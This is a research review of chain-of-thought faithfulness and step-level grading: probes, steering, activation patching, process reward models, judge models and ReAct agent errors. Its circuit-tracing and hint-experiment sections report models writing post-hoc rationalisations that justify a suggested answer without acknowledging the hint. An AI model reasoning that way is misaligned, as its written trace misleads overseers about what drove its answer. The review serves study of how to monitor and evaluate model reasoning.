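Logical deduction also had the lowest AUROC for the other four models, between 0.69 and 0.78. The answer was hardest to predict in advance on the task where the trace usually helped most, which fits Jia and Mu's finding that errors in a trace spread more on harder tasks.

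With an AUROC of 0.999 for predicting what the model said, the probe must have predicted most of the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Gemma 2 9B was right on 87.8% of the anachronism questions, so a perfect indicator of the right answer would have an AUROC of only about 0.88.

Replacing the trace with dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, which is consistent with the probe results. On the sport task, the probes could predict Gemma's answers in advance, but half of those answers changed without the trace. Gemma's activations contained information that predicted the answer, but the model apparently needed the trace to use it.

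On anachronisms, Gemma hardly needed a trace and seemed to have an answer before it began, yet it usually followed a misleading trace when given one. An evaluator who inserted mistakes would conclude that the answer depends on the trace, while one who removed the trace would conclude that it is unnecessary. The results are compatible if the model starts with an answer that later text can overturn.

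A trace can still be faithful when the model reaches its answer early, as Lanham and colleagues pointed out. If a model immediately identifies an iPhone at Iwo Jima as an anachronism, its trace can accurately give that as the reason for its answer.

Models do work out some answers while writing the trace. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues studied controlled multi-step arithmetic and found that models had not derived the answer when they finished reading the question, but computed the partial results as they wrote. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* reports that reasoning models use about as many of their layers per token as the models they were trained from, so their gains seem to come from the longer text. The theory about depth would lead one to expect both findings.

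### Steering towards the wrong answer

To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions that the models had answered correctly and pushed the activations towards the opposite answer at every token after the prompt:

new x = x + αw

Here α sets the strength of the push, and its sign determines whether the push is toward "yes" or "no". Asked whether a sentence about Lionel Messi was plausible, a model normally stated a true premise and correctly answered "no". With α = 8, it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and answered "yes".

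Random directions of equal size also changed answers, up to about half of them at high strengths, as expected from a model guessing between two options. The probe's direction changed more answers, and the difference was largest in the two largest models.

Most of the steered traces were unlike the Messi trace, which is a coherent argument from a false premise. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify a random sample of 200 traces in which steering had produced a wrong answer. It classified 47 as coherent arguments from a false premise, 40 as having true premises but a conclusion that did not follow, and 108 as having both faults. It labelled the remaining five sound, presumably by mistake. A second run gave the same label in 81.5% of cases. Over half of the sample therefore looks more like damaged reasoning than a skilful defence of the wrong answer, although damage alone would not easily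 produce the 47 coherent arguments.

Cox and colleagues also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so the steering may have selected "yes" or "no" directly. That would explain the traces with true premises and a wrong conclusion. An invented premise comes before the answer, so it is better evidence that the direction affects the reasoning. But the model may then have followed its own false premise, just as it followed GPT-5's wrong traces. An experimenter could test whether the text alone changes the answer by giving the steered trace to an unsteered copy of the model. If the copy gave the same answer, the text would be enough to explain the change.

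The answers of gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model in the study, were much harder to decode in advance than those of the other models, except on anachronisms, where the AUROC exceeded 0.9. Even on anachronisms, steering had little more effect than steering in a random direction. The model may depend more on its trace, as Cox and colleagues suggest, or this form of steering may be too crude for it.

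### The point at which an answer settles

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe, forced early answers and a text-reading monitor throughout the traces of two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The probe could identify the final answer far earlier than the monitor could, especially on easy MMLU questions that mainly test recall. The paper found more evidence of genuine reasoning on GPQA-Diamond. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

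Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning that follows an early, confident answer performative. The token savings show that this reasoning seldom changed the outcome, but it may still have included useful checks, as with truncated traces. The monitor also had a harder task than the probe, because it could detect an answer only once signs of it appeared in the text.

Some of the hesitation in the traces was genuine. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe detected large shifts in the predicted answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* cites work that found that reflection is mostly confirmatory and rarely changes the final answer. These findings are compatible, because a model may lose confidence in an answer, reconsider, and return to it.

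*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) looks for a "reasoning horizon", the step after which further text has a negligible or harmful effect on the answer. The horizon was about 85% of the way through the trace on GSM8K, about 80% on a bracket-matching task, and between 70% and 100% on artificial logic problems. After it, the models' activations still tracked the problem, another case of information being present without affecting the output. The paper concludes that influence is concentrated in the early and middle steps, but most of the trace appears to matter, given how late the horizon falls. On GSM8K, it was the fifth of six steps, and the sixth may only have restated the result.

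The answer is not always fixed by then, either. When Iwase and colleagues regenerated the last quarter of each of one reasoning model's traces on difficult science problems, only 45% of right answers reappeared. This figure comes from questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, where late changes are most likely.

### Copying states from a trace into a direct answer

On GSM8K problems, Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied a few internal features from runs with a reasoning trace into runs without one. This made the answer more probable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million.

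Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, patched activations in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks. They saved the activation at each token of the model's written reasoning about a question. Then they told the model to answer the same question without showing steps, and replaced the activation at the prompt's last token with one saved activation at a time. For Llama, 17% of the saved activations led to the right answer.

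A probe distinguished successful from failed states in Llama with an average AUROC of 0.84. Since early states succeed more often than late ones, the probe might only have been estimating each state's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested this with a control probe, shuffling the labels among states at the same position. The control probe reached only 0.55, so position explains little of the result.

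They then averaged each question's successful states (c⁺) and failed states (c⁻) and combined the averages into a direction:

d = c⁺ − ½c⁻

Finally, they turned the direct prompt's last activation to point along d, without changing the activation's length, and let the model answer. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Condition | Accuracy | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 1 |
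| Answer after a trace | 69% | 197 |
| Direct prompt, turned along the question's own d | 85% | 19 |
| Direct prompt, turned towards the question's failed states | 9% | 4 |
| Direct prompt, turned along the average d for the task | 46% | 8 |

For Qwen, the questions' own directions raised accuracy from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% after a trace.

Nobody could use this method to answer a new question, because building d requires knowing which states led to the right answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas tried about 185 states per question and checked each result against the answer key. Anyone with that key could instead choose a state that worked and be right on about 96% of the questions. The 85% is therefore not evidence that this is a better way to reason than writing a trace.

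On yes/no questions, d may contain little more than the answer. If the right answer is "yes", any state that pushes the model towards "yes" counts as successful, so the average of those states also pushes towards "yes". This could explain why Llama's accuracy on true-or-false logical expressions rose from 58% to 100% with only about three tokens of output.

Arithmetic is harder to explain this way. With each question's own direction, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 9% to 86%, but the model wrote an average of 39 tokens, including short calculations, although the prompt told it not to show its steps. The direction seems to have led the model to write a brief trace again, so the result is weak evidence that it could have answered without one. The result suggests that the states behind a trace contain question-specific information that can lead the model to the right calculation. The average direction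 for a task gave no overall gain, and when Mehrafarin and Konstas tried to predict each question's direction from the prompt alone, accuracy stayed at the level of direct answering.

### Tracing how a model reaches a number

Circuit tracing tries to follow the computation inside a model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They approximated the model's internal workings with features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and graphed how these features affected one another on a single prompt.

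Anthropic researchers compared genuine with rationalised arithmetic. One problem required the square root of 0.64, which the model could work out, and a graph of its internal computation showed it performing the step it wrote. Another required the cosine of a large number, which it could not work out. The user said the final answer was 4, and the next step was to multiply by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. A reader commenting on Anthropic's post about the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, compared this with how Claude writes rhymes, choosing the last word before finding a line that leads to it.

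A hint experiment can show that the suggested 4 changed the answer, and the graph also shows how the 4 led to the false step. But each graph covers only one prompt and describes an approximation of the model, which may differ from the model itself. These examples show that a model can rationalise in this way, but they don't measure how often it does.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes to look for rationalisation across many cases. They planted hints in multiple-choice questions and looked for traces that justified the hinted option without acknowledging the hint. This behaviour could be hard to detect from the text, but probes applied before the first token of the trace predicted it. Training the probes required examples with known hints, so a similar probe might miss an influence that nobody had thought to plant.

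### Errors that stated confidence misses

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether a model's activations reveal mistakes that its output does not mention. They gave small Llama and Qwen models arithmetic problems in two to four stages and replaced an earlier answer in the conversation with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. Probes on the activations distinguished conversations with a wrong answer from correct ones with an AUROC above 0.98. The best measure based on output probabilities reached 0.69. The models' ratings of their own confidence were almost all extreme, and error rates were similar for high and low ratings.

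This may not amount to knowledge of the error. Probes using activations averaged over the whole prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.91 at the embedding layer, before the network had done any computation, so the altered numbers must have been partly recognisable from the tokens alone. Probes also detected types of error they were not trained on, with an AUROC of at least 0.916. They therefore did not depend on features specific to one type, but different types might share some of these token-level clues.

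The same probes predicted no better than chance whether the planted error would turn a right final answer into a wrong one, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.53. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the models encode the error without acting on it. But there were few such cases to predict. The published percentages fit 86 questions per condition, and Qwen3-4B without thinking answered only 25 of them correctly when the history contained no error, so the planted error could have spoiled at most 25 answers.

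With thinking on, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on problems with a planted error fell from 27.9% to 1.2%, while the probe worked as well as before. Goel and colleagues state that the two variants share weights and differ only in the prompt template, which fits the variants' identical scores for every type of error left out of the probe's training. The comparison is poor evidence that thinking causes errors, because the thinking variant averaged only 89.5 tokens, very few for a reasoning model, and many of its outputs may have ended before reaching an answer.

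## Marking the steps: expert graders, benchmarks and judge models

Anyone with a question and a trace can try to mark each step as valid or invalid, whereas probing and patching require the model's weights. The marks can show where a trace went wrong and identify right answers that come with invalid reasoning, but they cannot establish whether the model used the steps it wrote.

### From 50 traces to 800,000 labels

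In 2022, Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong traces and judged 23 of them almost correct. They sorted these by the repair each one needed. Four contained only a calculation error, eight needed changes to the equations but not to the words, and 11 lacked one step.

These categories can be used to predict how much a calculator would help. LaMDA got about 86% of the questions wrong, so if 8% of its wrong traces needed only a calculator, adding one should have raised accuracy by about seven points. The actual gain was about three points, but the 8% represents only four traces, which is too few for a precise forecast.

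The number of right answers with bad reasoning is also uncertain. Wei and colleagues report two out of 50 in one part of their paper and one in another, and some of the traces they accepted contain false statements. In one problem, 14 of 40 pieces of pie remained, and the model had to work out how many the guests had taken. It wrote that the guests ate 14, subtracted 14 from 40 and correctly answered 26. Wei's group accepted the mathematics and noted that the model had reversed the meaning, but a stricter grader would have marked the step wrong.

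For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI worked on a far larger scale. They had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems, and released the labels as PRM800K. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and easy to check but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They were given the final answer but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of test questions.

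These labels are a poor measure of how often models reason badly. For most of the project, Lightman and colleagues chose solutions that had wrong answers but got high scores from their best automatic marker, because they expected to learn more from correcting the marker's mistakes. Only 14% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer.

### Why graders look for the first wrong step

In the main phase of PRM800K, labellers stopped at the first step they marked as negative. The library trace that ends at 171 shows why later steps are hard to label.

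| Step | Marked by itself | Marked as part of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| The shelves hold 3 × 24 = 72 books | Right | Right |
| After lending 15, the library has 57 | Right | Right |
| The donation is twice as many, which is 114 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 57 + 114 = 171 | Right | Wrong |

The last sum is correct, but one of its numbers is false. Three of the four steps are right if the sum is judged only on its arithmetic, and two are right if its numbers must also be true. Splitting the first sentence into two steps would change both proportions. Under either standard, the first wrong step is the statement about the donation. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a common convention in which graders look for the first step that is incorrect or that makes the right solution impossible to reach without revision. They label everything before that step correct and everything after it incorrect.

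The convention of labelling every step after the first error incorrect suits a finished solution better than the raw trace of a reasoning model. If a model wrongly reaches 171, then goes back to the word "twice" and corrects its answer to 87, a grader following this convention will mark the correction incorrect too.

Marking steps also requires deciding where each one begins and ends. Solutions are usually split at line breaks, but some models put one after every short sentence and others write long paragraphs. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed the line breaks from their solutions, had a single model insert new ones, and discarded any solution whose final answer changed.

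Zheng and colleagues' graders had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could consult reference solutions, but they often disagreed about the first wrong step. Three experts marked each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. Zheng and colleagues dropped about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five experts agreed. Among the solutions they kept from GSM8K, the first three experts had agreed on 95.9% of those without an error and 66.7% of those with one. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the figures were 80.1% and 47.8%. The experts did not score every step, so we don't know how much more they would have disagreed about that.

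### Right answers that contain an error

The 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench came from 12 open Qwen and Llama models. For each source of problems, half the solutions have right final answers, and the table covers only those.

| Source of problems | Right answers examined | Containing a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
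| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The GSM8K rate is close to the one or two in 50 that Wei's group found on the same problem set. The rate rises much more from GSM8K to Omni-MATH than the length of the solutions can explain. Solutions averaged about five steps on GSM8K and eight on Omni-MATH, so if the error rate per step were constant, 3.5% would rise only to about 6%.

The experts counted missing conditions and missing justifications as errors, so some of these solutions may have had the right idea and a gap in the argument rather than succeeding by luck. But dropping the disputed solutions probably lowered the error rates, because experts disagreed far more often about solutions with errors. The solutions come from 2024 models, and stronger models would presumably make fewer errors on the same problems.

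Zheng and colleagues take this as a warning about reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers. On problems like those in Omni-MATH, such training would have rewarded flawed solutions slightly more often than sound ones.

### Grading whole proofs

A proof has no final number to check, and it can fail even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. It might write that 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16, and conclude that the claim holds. Both sums are correct, but two examples do not establish a general claim. For a valid proof, the model could write the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 and show that their sum is 2(a + b + 1).

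*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) presents the first evaluation of models' written proofs on problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition that requires full arguments. It tested 11 reasoning models, including some of the best then available. Such models already did well on AIME, which checks only final answers, but the evaluation found substantial limitations in their proofs.

That verdict dates from March 2025 and is not a guide to current models. Google announced in July 2025 that an advanced version of Gemini had officially reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites this announcement and another work's claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could do the same. A competition has only a few problems, so neither result gives a reliable error rate.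 Competition graders also mark the finished proof instead of the trace before it, so a model can get full marks after many false starts.

### Sound traces, lucky guesses and rationalisations

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) distinguish sound traces from two kinds of flawed ones. In a lucky guess, wrong reasoning reaches the right answer, as when a trace for the library problem omits the loan and adds 72 + 15 = 87. In a post-hoc rationalisation, the model works backwards from an answer, as Claude did with the cosine problem.

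In one study, GPT-4o labelled 15,282 traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. A judge that reads only the text can recognise a rationalisation only if the text shows signs of it. If a model worked backwards from an answer but wrote normal-looking steps, the judge would accept its reasoning as sound.

The judge also labelled behaviours, such as self-correction, expressing doubt, and whether a model's confidence matched the strength of its reasoning. Nyandwi and colleagues then calculated how much each behaviour was associated with right answers:

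lift = P(right answer | behaviour present) − P(right answer | behaviour absent)

For text-only models, the lift was 79.6 percentage points for well-matched confidence, 12.4 for self-correction, 1.0 for testing alternatives and −13.9 for expressing doubt. Models trained to reason showed the last three behaviours much more often than comparable models, but their confidence was no better matched. The paper therefore concludes that this training does not favour the behaviours most associated with success.

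The 79.6 points are hard to interpret because GPT-4o saw the correct answer before it labelled the trace. A confident trace looks overconfident to a judge that has been shown its answer is wrong. The confidence label does not simply copy correctness, since GPT-4o rated confidence as well matched in 95.9% of sound traces and only 3.4% of lucky guesses. But GPT-4o also labelled the reasoning, so a poor rating there could have influenced the confidence label.

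Difficulty also affects the comparison, because a hard question may produce both more self-correction and more wrong answers. Nyandwi and colleagues controlled for this by sampling eight traces for each of 250 mathematics problems and comparing traces of the same problem. In the thinking version of Qwen3-4B, self-correction now raised the chance of a right answer by 27 points, almost as much as well-matched confidence did (31 points). Expressing doubt made almost no difference. Reasoning training amplifies self-correction, so the paper's conclusion seems too strong for this behaviour.

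Nyandwi's group also measured how often models reached a right answer despite at least one failure in the trace. On MATH-500, thinking models did so in 40.8% of such traces and other models in 17.8%. The group calls this recovery, but its list of failures includes lucky guesses, which have right answers by definition. The rate therefore combines errors that the model repaired with uncorrected errors that happened not to affect the answer.

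### Training a model to mark steps

Expert marking is too slow for routine use, so developers train process reward models, which score each step automatically. Lightman and colleagues trained one to predict the label a human would give each step. They scored a solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that its steps were correct. If the four steps of the 171 trace received probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.20 and 0.90, the solution would score about 0.17.

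They used these scores to choose among 100 solutions to each question from recent science and mathematics exams. The chosen solution had the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had different training data, but process reward models also did better in a smaller experiment where both kinds of model learned from the same solutions. However, these tests measure how well a process reward model finds solutions with right answers, and only indirectly how well it finds invalid steps.

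*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes human labels as accurate but expensive and limited in scale. Math-Shepherd, an open process reward model, learned from a cheaper substitute. Its developers labelled each step by estimating the chance that it leads to the right final answer. One way to do this is to have a model continue the trace from that step K times:

step score = continuations that reach the right answer / K

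This measures how useful a step is to the model that continues it, which can differ greatly from whether the step is valid. Some invented results for the library question, with K = 8, illustrate the difference.

| Step | Valid? | Right answers out of 8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donation is twice 15, which is 30 | Yes | 8 | 1.00 |
| The donation is 15 books, so add 15 to the original 72 | No | 8 | 1.00 |
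| The donation is 114, but the model often notices its mistake | No | 5 | 0.63 |
| If x is the final number of books, then x − 30 = 57, but the model handles equations badly | Yes | 3 | 0.38 |

The second step scores as well as the first because its two mistakes cancel out, and the fourth scores badly because of what the model does next. With a stronger model, the third and fourth steps might both score 1 with their wording unchanged.

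Jia and Mu corrupted steps in traces, and their results suggest how large the problem could be. On GSM8K, Gemma followed the error in only 3.9% of its continuations and otherwise recovered the right answer. Scoring the corrupted steps by the share of continuations that reached the right answer would therefore give them an average of about 0.96.

Developers can instead compare the success rate after a step with the rate before it. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) does this for traces about testing software, and warns that a lenient threshold may make some positive labels unreliable. When its researchers checked 450 step labels, they changed 46, or 10%. Because they were correcting existing labels, they probably agreed with them more often than if they had labelled the same steps from scratch. Comparing success rates would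 also miss the second step in the table if the model was already certain to reach 87 before that step.

### Testing the markers

ProcessBench tests automatic markers against the experts' labels. A marker has to identify the first wrong step or report that there isn't one. If E is its accuracy on solutions with an error and S its accuracy on sound solutions, its score is

F1 = 2ES / (E + S)

A marker that never reports an error gets S = 1 and E = 0, so it scores zero. One that is right on 90% of the sound solutions and 50% of the flawed ones scores 0.64.

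The process reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2024 mostly failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. They did worse than general models prompted to criticise each step, and worse than a process reward model that the researchers trained on the human labels in PRM800K. This is some evidence that human labels are better training data than estimated success rates, although the underlying models also differed. The best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, was competitive with GPT-4o but did worse than OpenAI's o1-mini.

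The amount and reliability of step labels still seem to matter for this task. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had additional large-scale step supervision, achieved the best overall ProcessBench result. A reward model trained on pseudo-labels, a less reliable substitute, scored very low.

A newer benchmark, *MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), marks the steps that models write themselves. It contains 1,340 questions about images and videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the necessary steps for each question, and people corrected them. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, splits a trace into steps and compares them with these reference steps. Precision is the share of the trace's steps that are correct and relevant, recall is the share of the reference steps that the trace contains, and F1 combines the two. A separate score measures freedom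 from hallucination. The table gives results on the image questions, in percent.

| Model | Right answers | Precision | Recall | Step F1 | Freedom from hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.3 | 39.9 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 67.9 | 39.6 | 59.2 | 46.2 | 94.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61.1 | 25.6 | 53.6 | 33.2 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, thinking | 70.6 | 23.4 | 58.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 |

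Huang and colleagues conclude that the traces are much less correct than the answers. The problem may be milder than that, because every model's hallucination score is above 90%. Low precision seems to come largely from extra steps. The references average about four steps, so a trace with all four and 12 true but unneeded steps has a precision of only 25%.

Extra steps also complicate comparisons between models. Users cannot see the raw traces of GPT-5, o3 or the Gemini models, so Huang's group prompted these models to write step-by-step reasoning in their answers. All four had higher precision than any model with a visible trace, perhaps because an explanation written for a reader contains fewer detours. Gemini 2.5 Pro may also benefit from having drafted the reference steps.

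### Valid steps that add nothing

Training a marker to find errors doesn't teach it to flag steps that are true but useless. In *Valid ≠ Necessary*, Lee and Yu (2026) tested this by inserting over 20,000 such steps into solutions to GSM8K problems. They used five kinds of step, which the table illustrates using the library step "The donation is twice 15, which is 30".

| Kind | Invented example |
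|---|---|
| Duplication | The donation is twice 15, which is 30. |
| Paraphrase | So the library receives 30 donated books. |
| Excessive splitting | Twice 15 means 15 + 15. Adding 15 and 15 gives 30. |
| Circular reasoning | Half of 30 is 15, so the donation is indeed 30. |
| Irrelevance | The number 30 is also divisible by 6. |

GPT-4o wrote all the inserted steps except the duplicates. In a manual check of 30 examples of each kind it wrote, excessive splitting had the most failures, with four. The process reward models that Lee and Yu tested largely failed to penalise the inserted steps.

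Training on PRM800K's distinction between positive and neutral steps could have enabled a grading model to detect a lack of progress. But when Lightman and colleagues scored whole solutions, they got the best results by counting neutral steps as positive. This is sensible for picking right answers, but it removes the penalty for steps that make no progress.

Lee and Yu built a measure of each step's usefulness from four signals, including how similar the step is to the previous one and how relevant it is to the question. They then deleted or condensed the steps that scored badly and had Llama-3.1-8B derive the answer again from what remained. This shortened the traces by 31–53% with little loss of accuracy, while random deletion at similar levels of compression did not preserve accuracy. As with other shortened traces, this does not show that the model could have skipped those steps when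 it first solved the problem. Another model rewrote the condensed steps, which might have made the reasoning clearer as well as shorter.

### How closely judges agree with people

The percentage of labels on which two graders agree can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose two graders each call 90% of steps right, but choose them at random. They still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the steps. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

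κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If these graders agreed on 84% of the steps, κ would be only 0.11, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

*PRO-Step* (2026) reports 84% agreement between its researchers and a judge model on the steps of 50 traces that combine reasoning with searches. In its audits, κ was 0.82 for answer steps, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning. The judge was least reliable on reasoning, which a final-answer check cannot cover. The reasoning label depended on whether a passage gave "new useful information", a vaguer question than whether an answer is right.

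In Nyandwi and colleagues' study, a manual check of 120 traces agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1% of decisions about six behaviours, with a κ of 0.90. Other judge models agreed with GPT-4o less, with an average κ of 0.46 to 0.56 across all behaviours. If the checker could see GPT-4o's labels, they might have been inclined to accept them, which would explain some of the gap. The six behaviours did not include lucky guesses or rationalisations, so the κ of 0.90 does not apply to those labels.

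Huang and colleagues compared their judge's scores with those of human experts on 300 cases. Answer accuracy differed by less than 1%, and step scores differed slightly. However, totals can be similar even when the judge and the experts disagree on individual cases. A judge that wrongly accepts ten steps and wrongly rejects ten others gets the same total as a perfect one.

Much less is known about which errors judges miss. The ProcessBench experts did not have to record the type of each error, so the benchmark's scores can show that a judge fails on harder problems, but not whether it misses gaps in an argument more often than miscalculations. The clearest weakness is in detecting Lee and Yu's unneeded steps. The wording of a judge's instructions probably matters too, as it did for planted hints.

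Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *V-REX*, consider judge models and estimated success rates too unreliable for a benchmark. They had experts break 702 visual problems into chains of smaller questions. At each stage, a model picks either the most helpful next question or the answer to the current one from a fixed list, so a program can mark the choice without a judge model. Because the experts supply the steps, the benchmark tests whether a model can carry out a good line of reasoning but doesn't show whether the model's own trace would contain one.

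### Do step scores add anything to the answer?

If step scores closely track whether the final answer is correct, marking the steps might cost a lot and reveal little. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) reports a strong correlation between the two on 283 graduate-level science and engineering problems with diagrams. One of its scores measures how well a trace covers the important points in a reference solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 87 on this score when its answer was right and 62 when it was wrong.

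Its combined step score does not track accuracy across all the models. Bagel, an open model that can generate images, got 4.8% of the text answers right and had a combined score of 47. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38.3% right but scored only 38, because a model that writes only text gets zero for every step that is drawn in the reference solution. This mismatch reflects the scoring rule more than the quality of the reasoning.

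The relationship also varies by subject. *EvalQReason* (Freja, Catak and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the token probabilities of 7-billion-parameter models shifted from one step to the next. In mathematics, these shifts predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of up to 0.97, but on medical questions they contained very little information. A measure trained to predict whether the final answer is right also learns to treat lucky guesses and sound derivations alike, because both have right answers.

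The expert labels in ProcessBench allow a more direct check. The correlation between a solution having a right final answer and the experts finding no wrong step in it is 0.97 on GSM8K, 0.83 on MATH, 0.72 on OlympiadBench and 0.56 on Omni-MATH. These figures are calculated from the published counts, and they depend on using equal numbers of right and wrong answers and on discarding the few solutions with a wrong answer but no wrong step.

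Marking the steps therefore adds little to checking the answers on school word problems, at least for finding errors. On the two sets of olympiad-level problems, the answers and the step labels are still clearly related, but 42% of the solutions with right answers contain an error in their steps. Those errors matter to a developer who rewards these solutions in training or a mathematician who wants to reuse the argument, but not to someone who only wants to know which of two models gives more right answers.

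## Records of agents that reason and act

A grader can check more in an agent's trajectory than in a written solution, because the grader can compare the agent's claims with evidence from outside the model. But acting also allows errors that a written solution cannot contain.

### Fewer invented facts, more faulty reasoning

In the paper that introduced ReAct, Yao and colleagues read PaLM-540B's attempts at HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia articles. They took about 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones from ReAct, and the same number from chain-of-thought prompting with no access to Wikipedia, then sorted them into the categories below.

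| Category | ReAct | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers: sound reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Right answers: invented reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
| Wrong answers: faulty reasoning, including repeated loops | 47% | 16% |
| Wrong answers: search found nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Wrong answers: invented reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Wrong answers: correct, but not worded like the reference | 29% | 28% |

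Outside evidence did not raise accuracy on these questions, but it changed the errors. ReAct, which searches for evidence, answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 29.4% for chain-of-thought prompting, which does not search. Multiplying the shares in the table by each method's failure rate gives the percentage of all questions that failed because of each error. Invented facts or reasoning caused chain-of-thought prompting to fail on about 40% of questions. Faulty reasoning caused ReAct to fail on about 34%, compared with 11% for chain-of-thought prompting, and useless searches caused ReAct to fail on another 17%.

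Yao and colleagues think that alternating thoughts with actions gives a model less freedom to organise its reasoning, and that a model has trouble recovering from a useless search. They suspect that the loops arose because the model always chose the most likely next token. The 0% for invention may be slightly too low, because each attempt seems to have received only one label, and an attempt in which the model searched in vain and then made something up could have been counted as a search failure.

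ReAct and self-consistency voting seem to fail on partly different questions, since combining them worked better than either alone. When ReAct had no answer after seven steps, the system switched to a self-consistency vote over 21 traces. The combination scored 35.1% on HotpotQA, against 33.4% for the vote alone. These results come from a 2022 model, and search has improved a great deal since, but an agent still has to reason about what its search returns.

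### Did the interleaved reasoning cause the gains?

ReAct's advantage looked much larger in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks with commands such as "go to cabinet 2". The agent solved 71% of the tasks with the best ReAct prompt and 45% with the best prompt without written thoughts. The prompts contained worked examples of the same kind of task the agent had to do.

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether the examples mattered more than the thoughts. They moved all the thoughts in the examples to the beginning, replaced them with a placebo unrelated to the task, or used examples of a different kind of task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

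| Model | Original ReAct prompt | Thoughts at the beginning | Placebo thoughts | Examples of another kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6.6 |

"On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models" concludes that ReAct's performance depends on how closely the examples resemble the task, and not on the content of the thoughts or on interleaving them with actions. The results are good evidence that interleaving doesn't explain the performance, since all three GPT models did better when the thoughts came at the beginning. The evidence that content doesn't matter is weaker, because Claude, the strongest of the four models on the original prompt, solved 34 of 60 tasks with that prompt but only 18 with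 placebo thoughts.

The examples also teach the wording of the commands, so the sharp drop in the last column does not show that the models were merely copying. A model given only examples of examining an object may fail to put one down because it was never shown the command. Another test avoids this problem because its task needed no new commands. When GPT-3.5 Instruct was given examples of putting one object somewhere and had to do the same with two, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%.

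*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence from newer models. It tested ReAct agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. GPT-5-mini's success rate on the harder tasks rose from 42.0% to 54.2% with an added instruction to inspect the apps' content instead of assuming it. Guidance on how to approach a task can therefore help a newer agent even when it contains no solution to copy. The experiment did not vary the examples or the position of the thoughts, so it does not replicate the 2024 tests.

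### Errors that need more than one step

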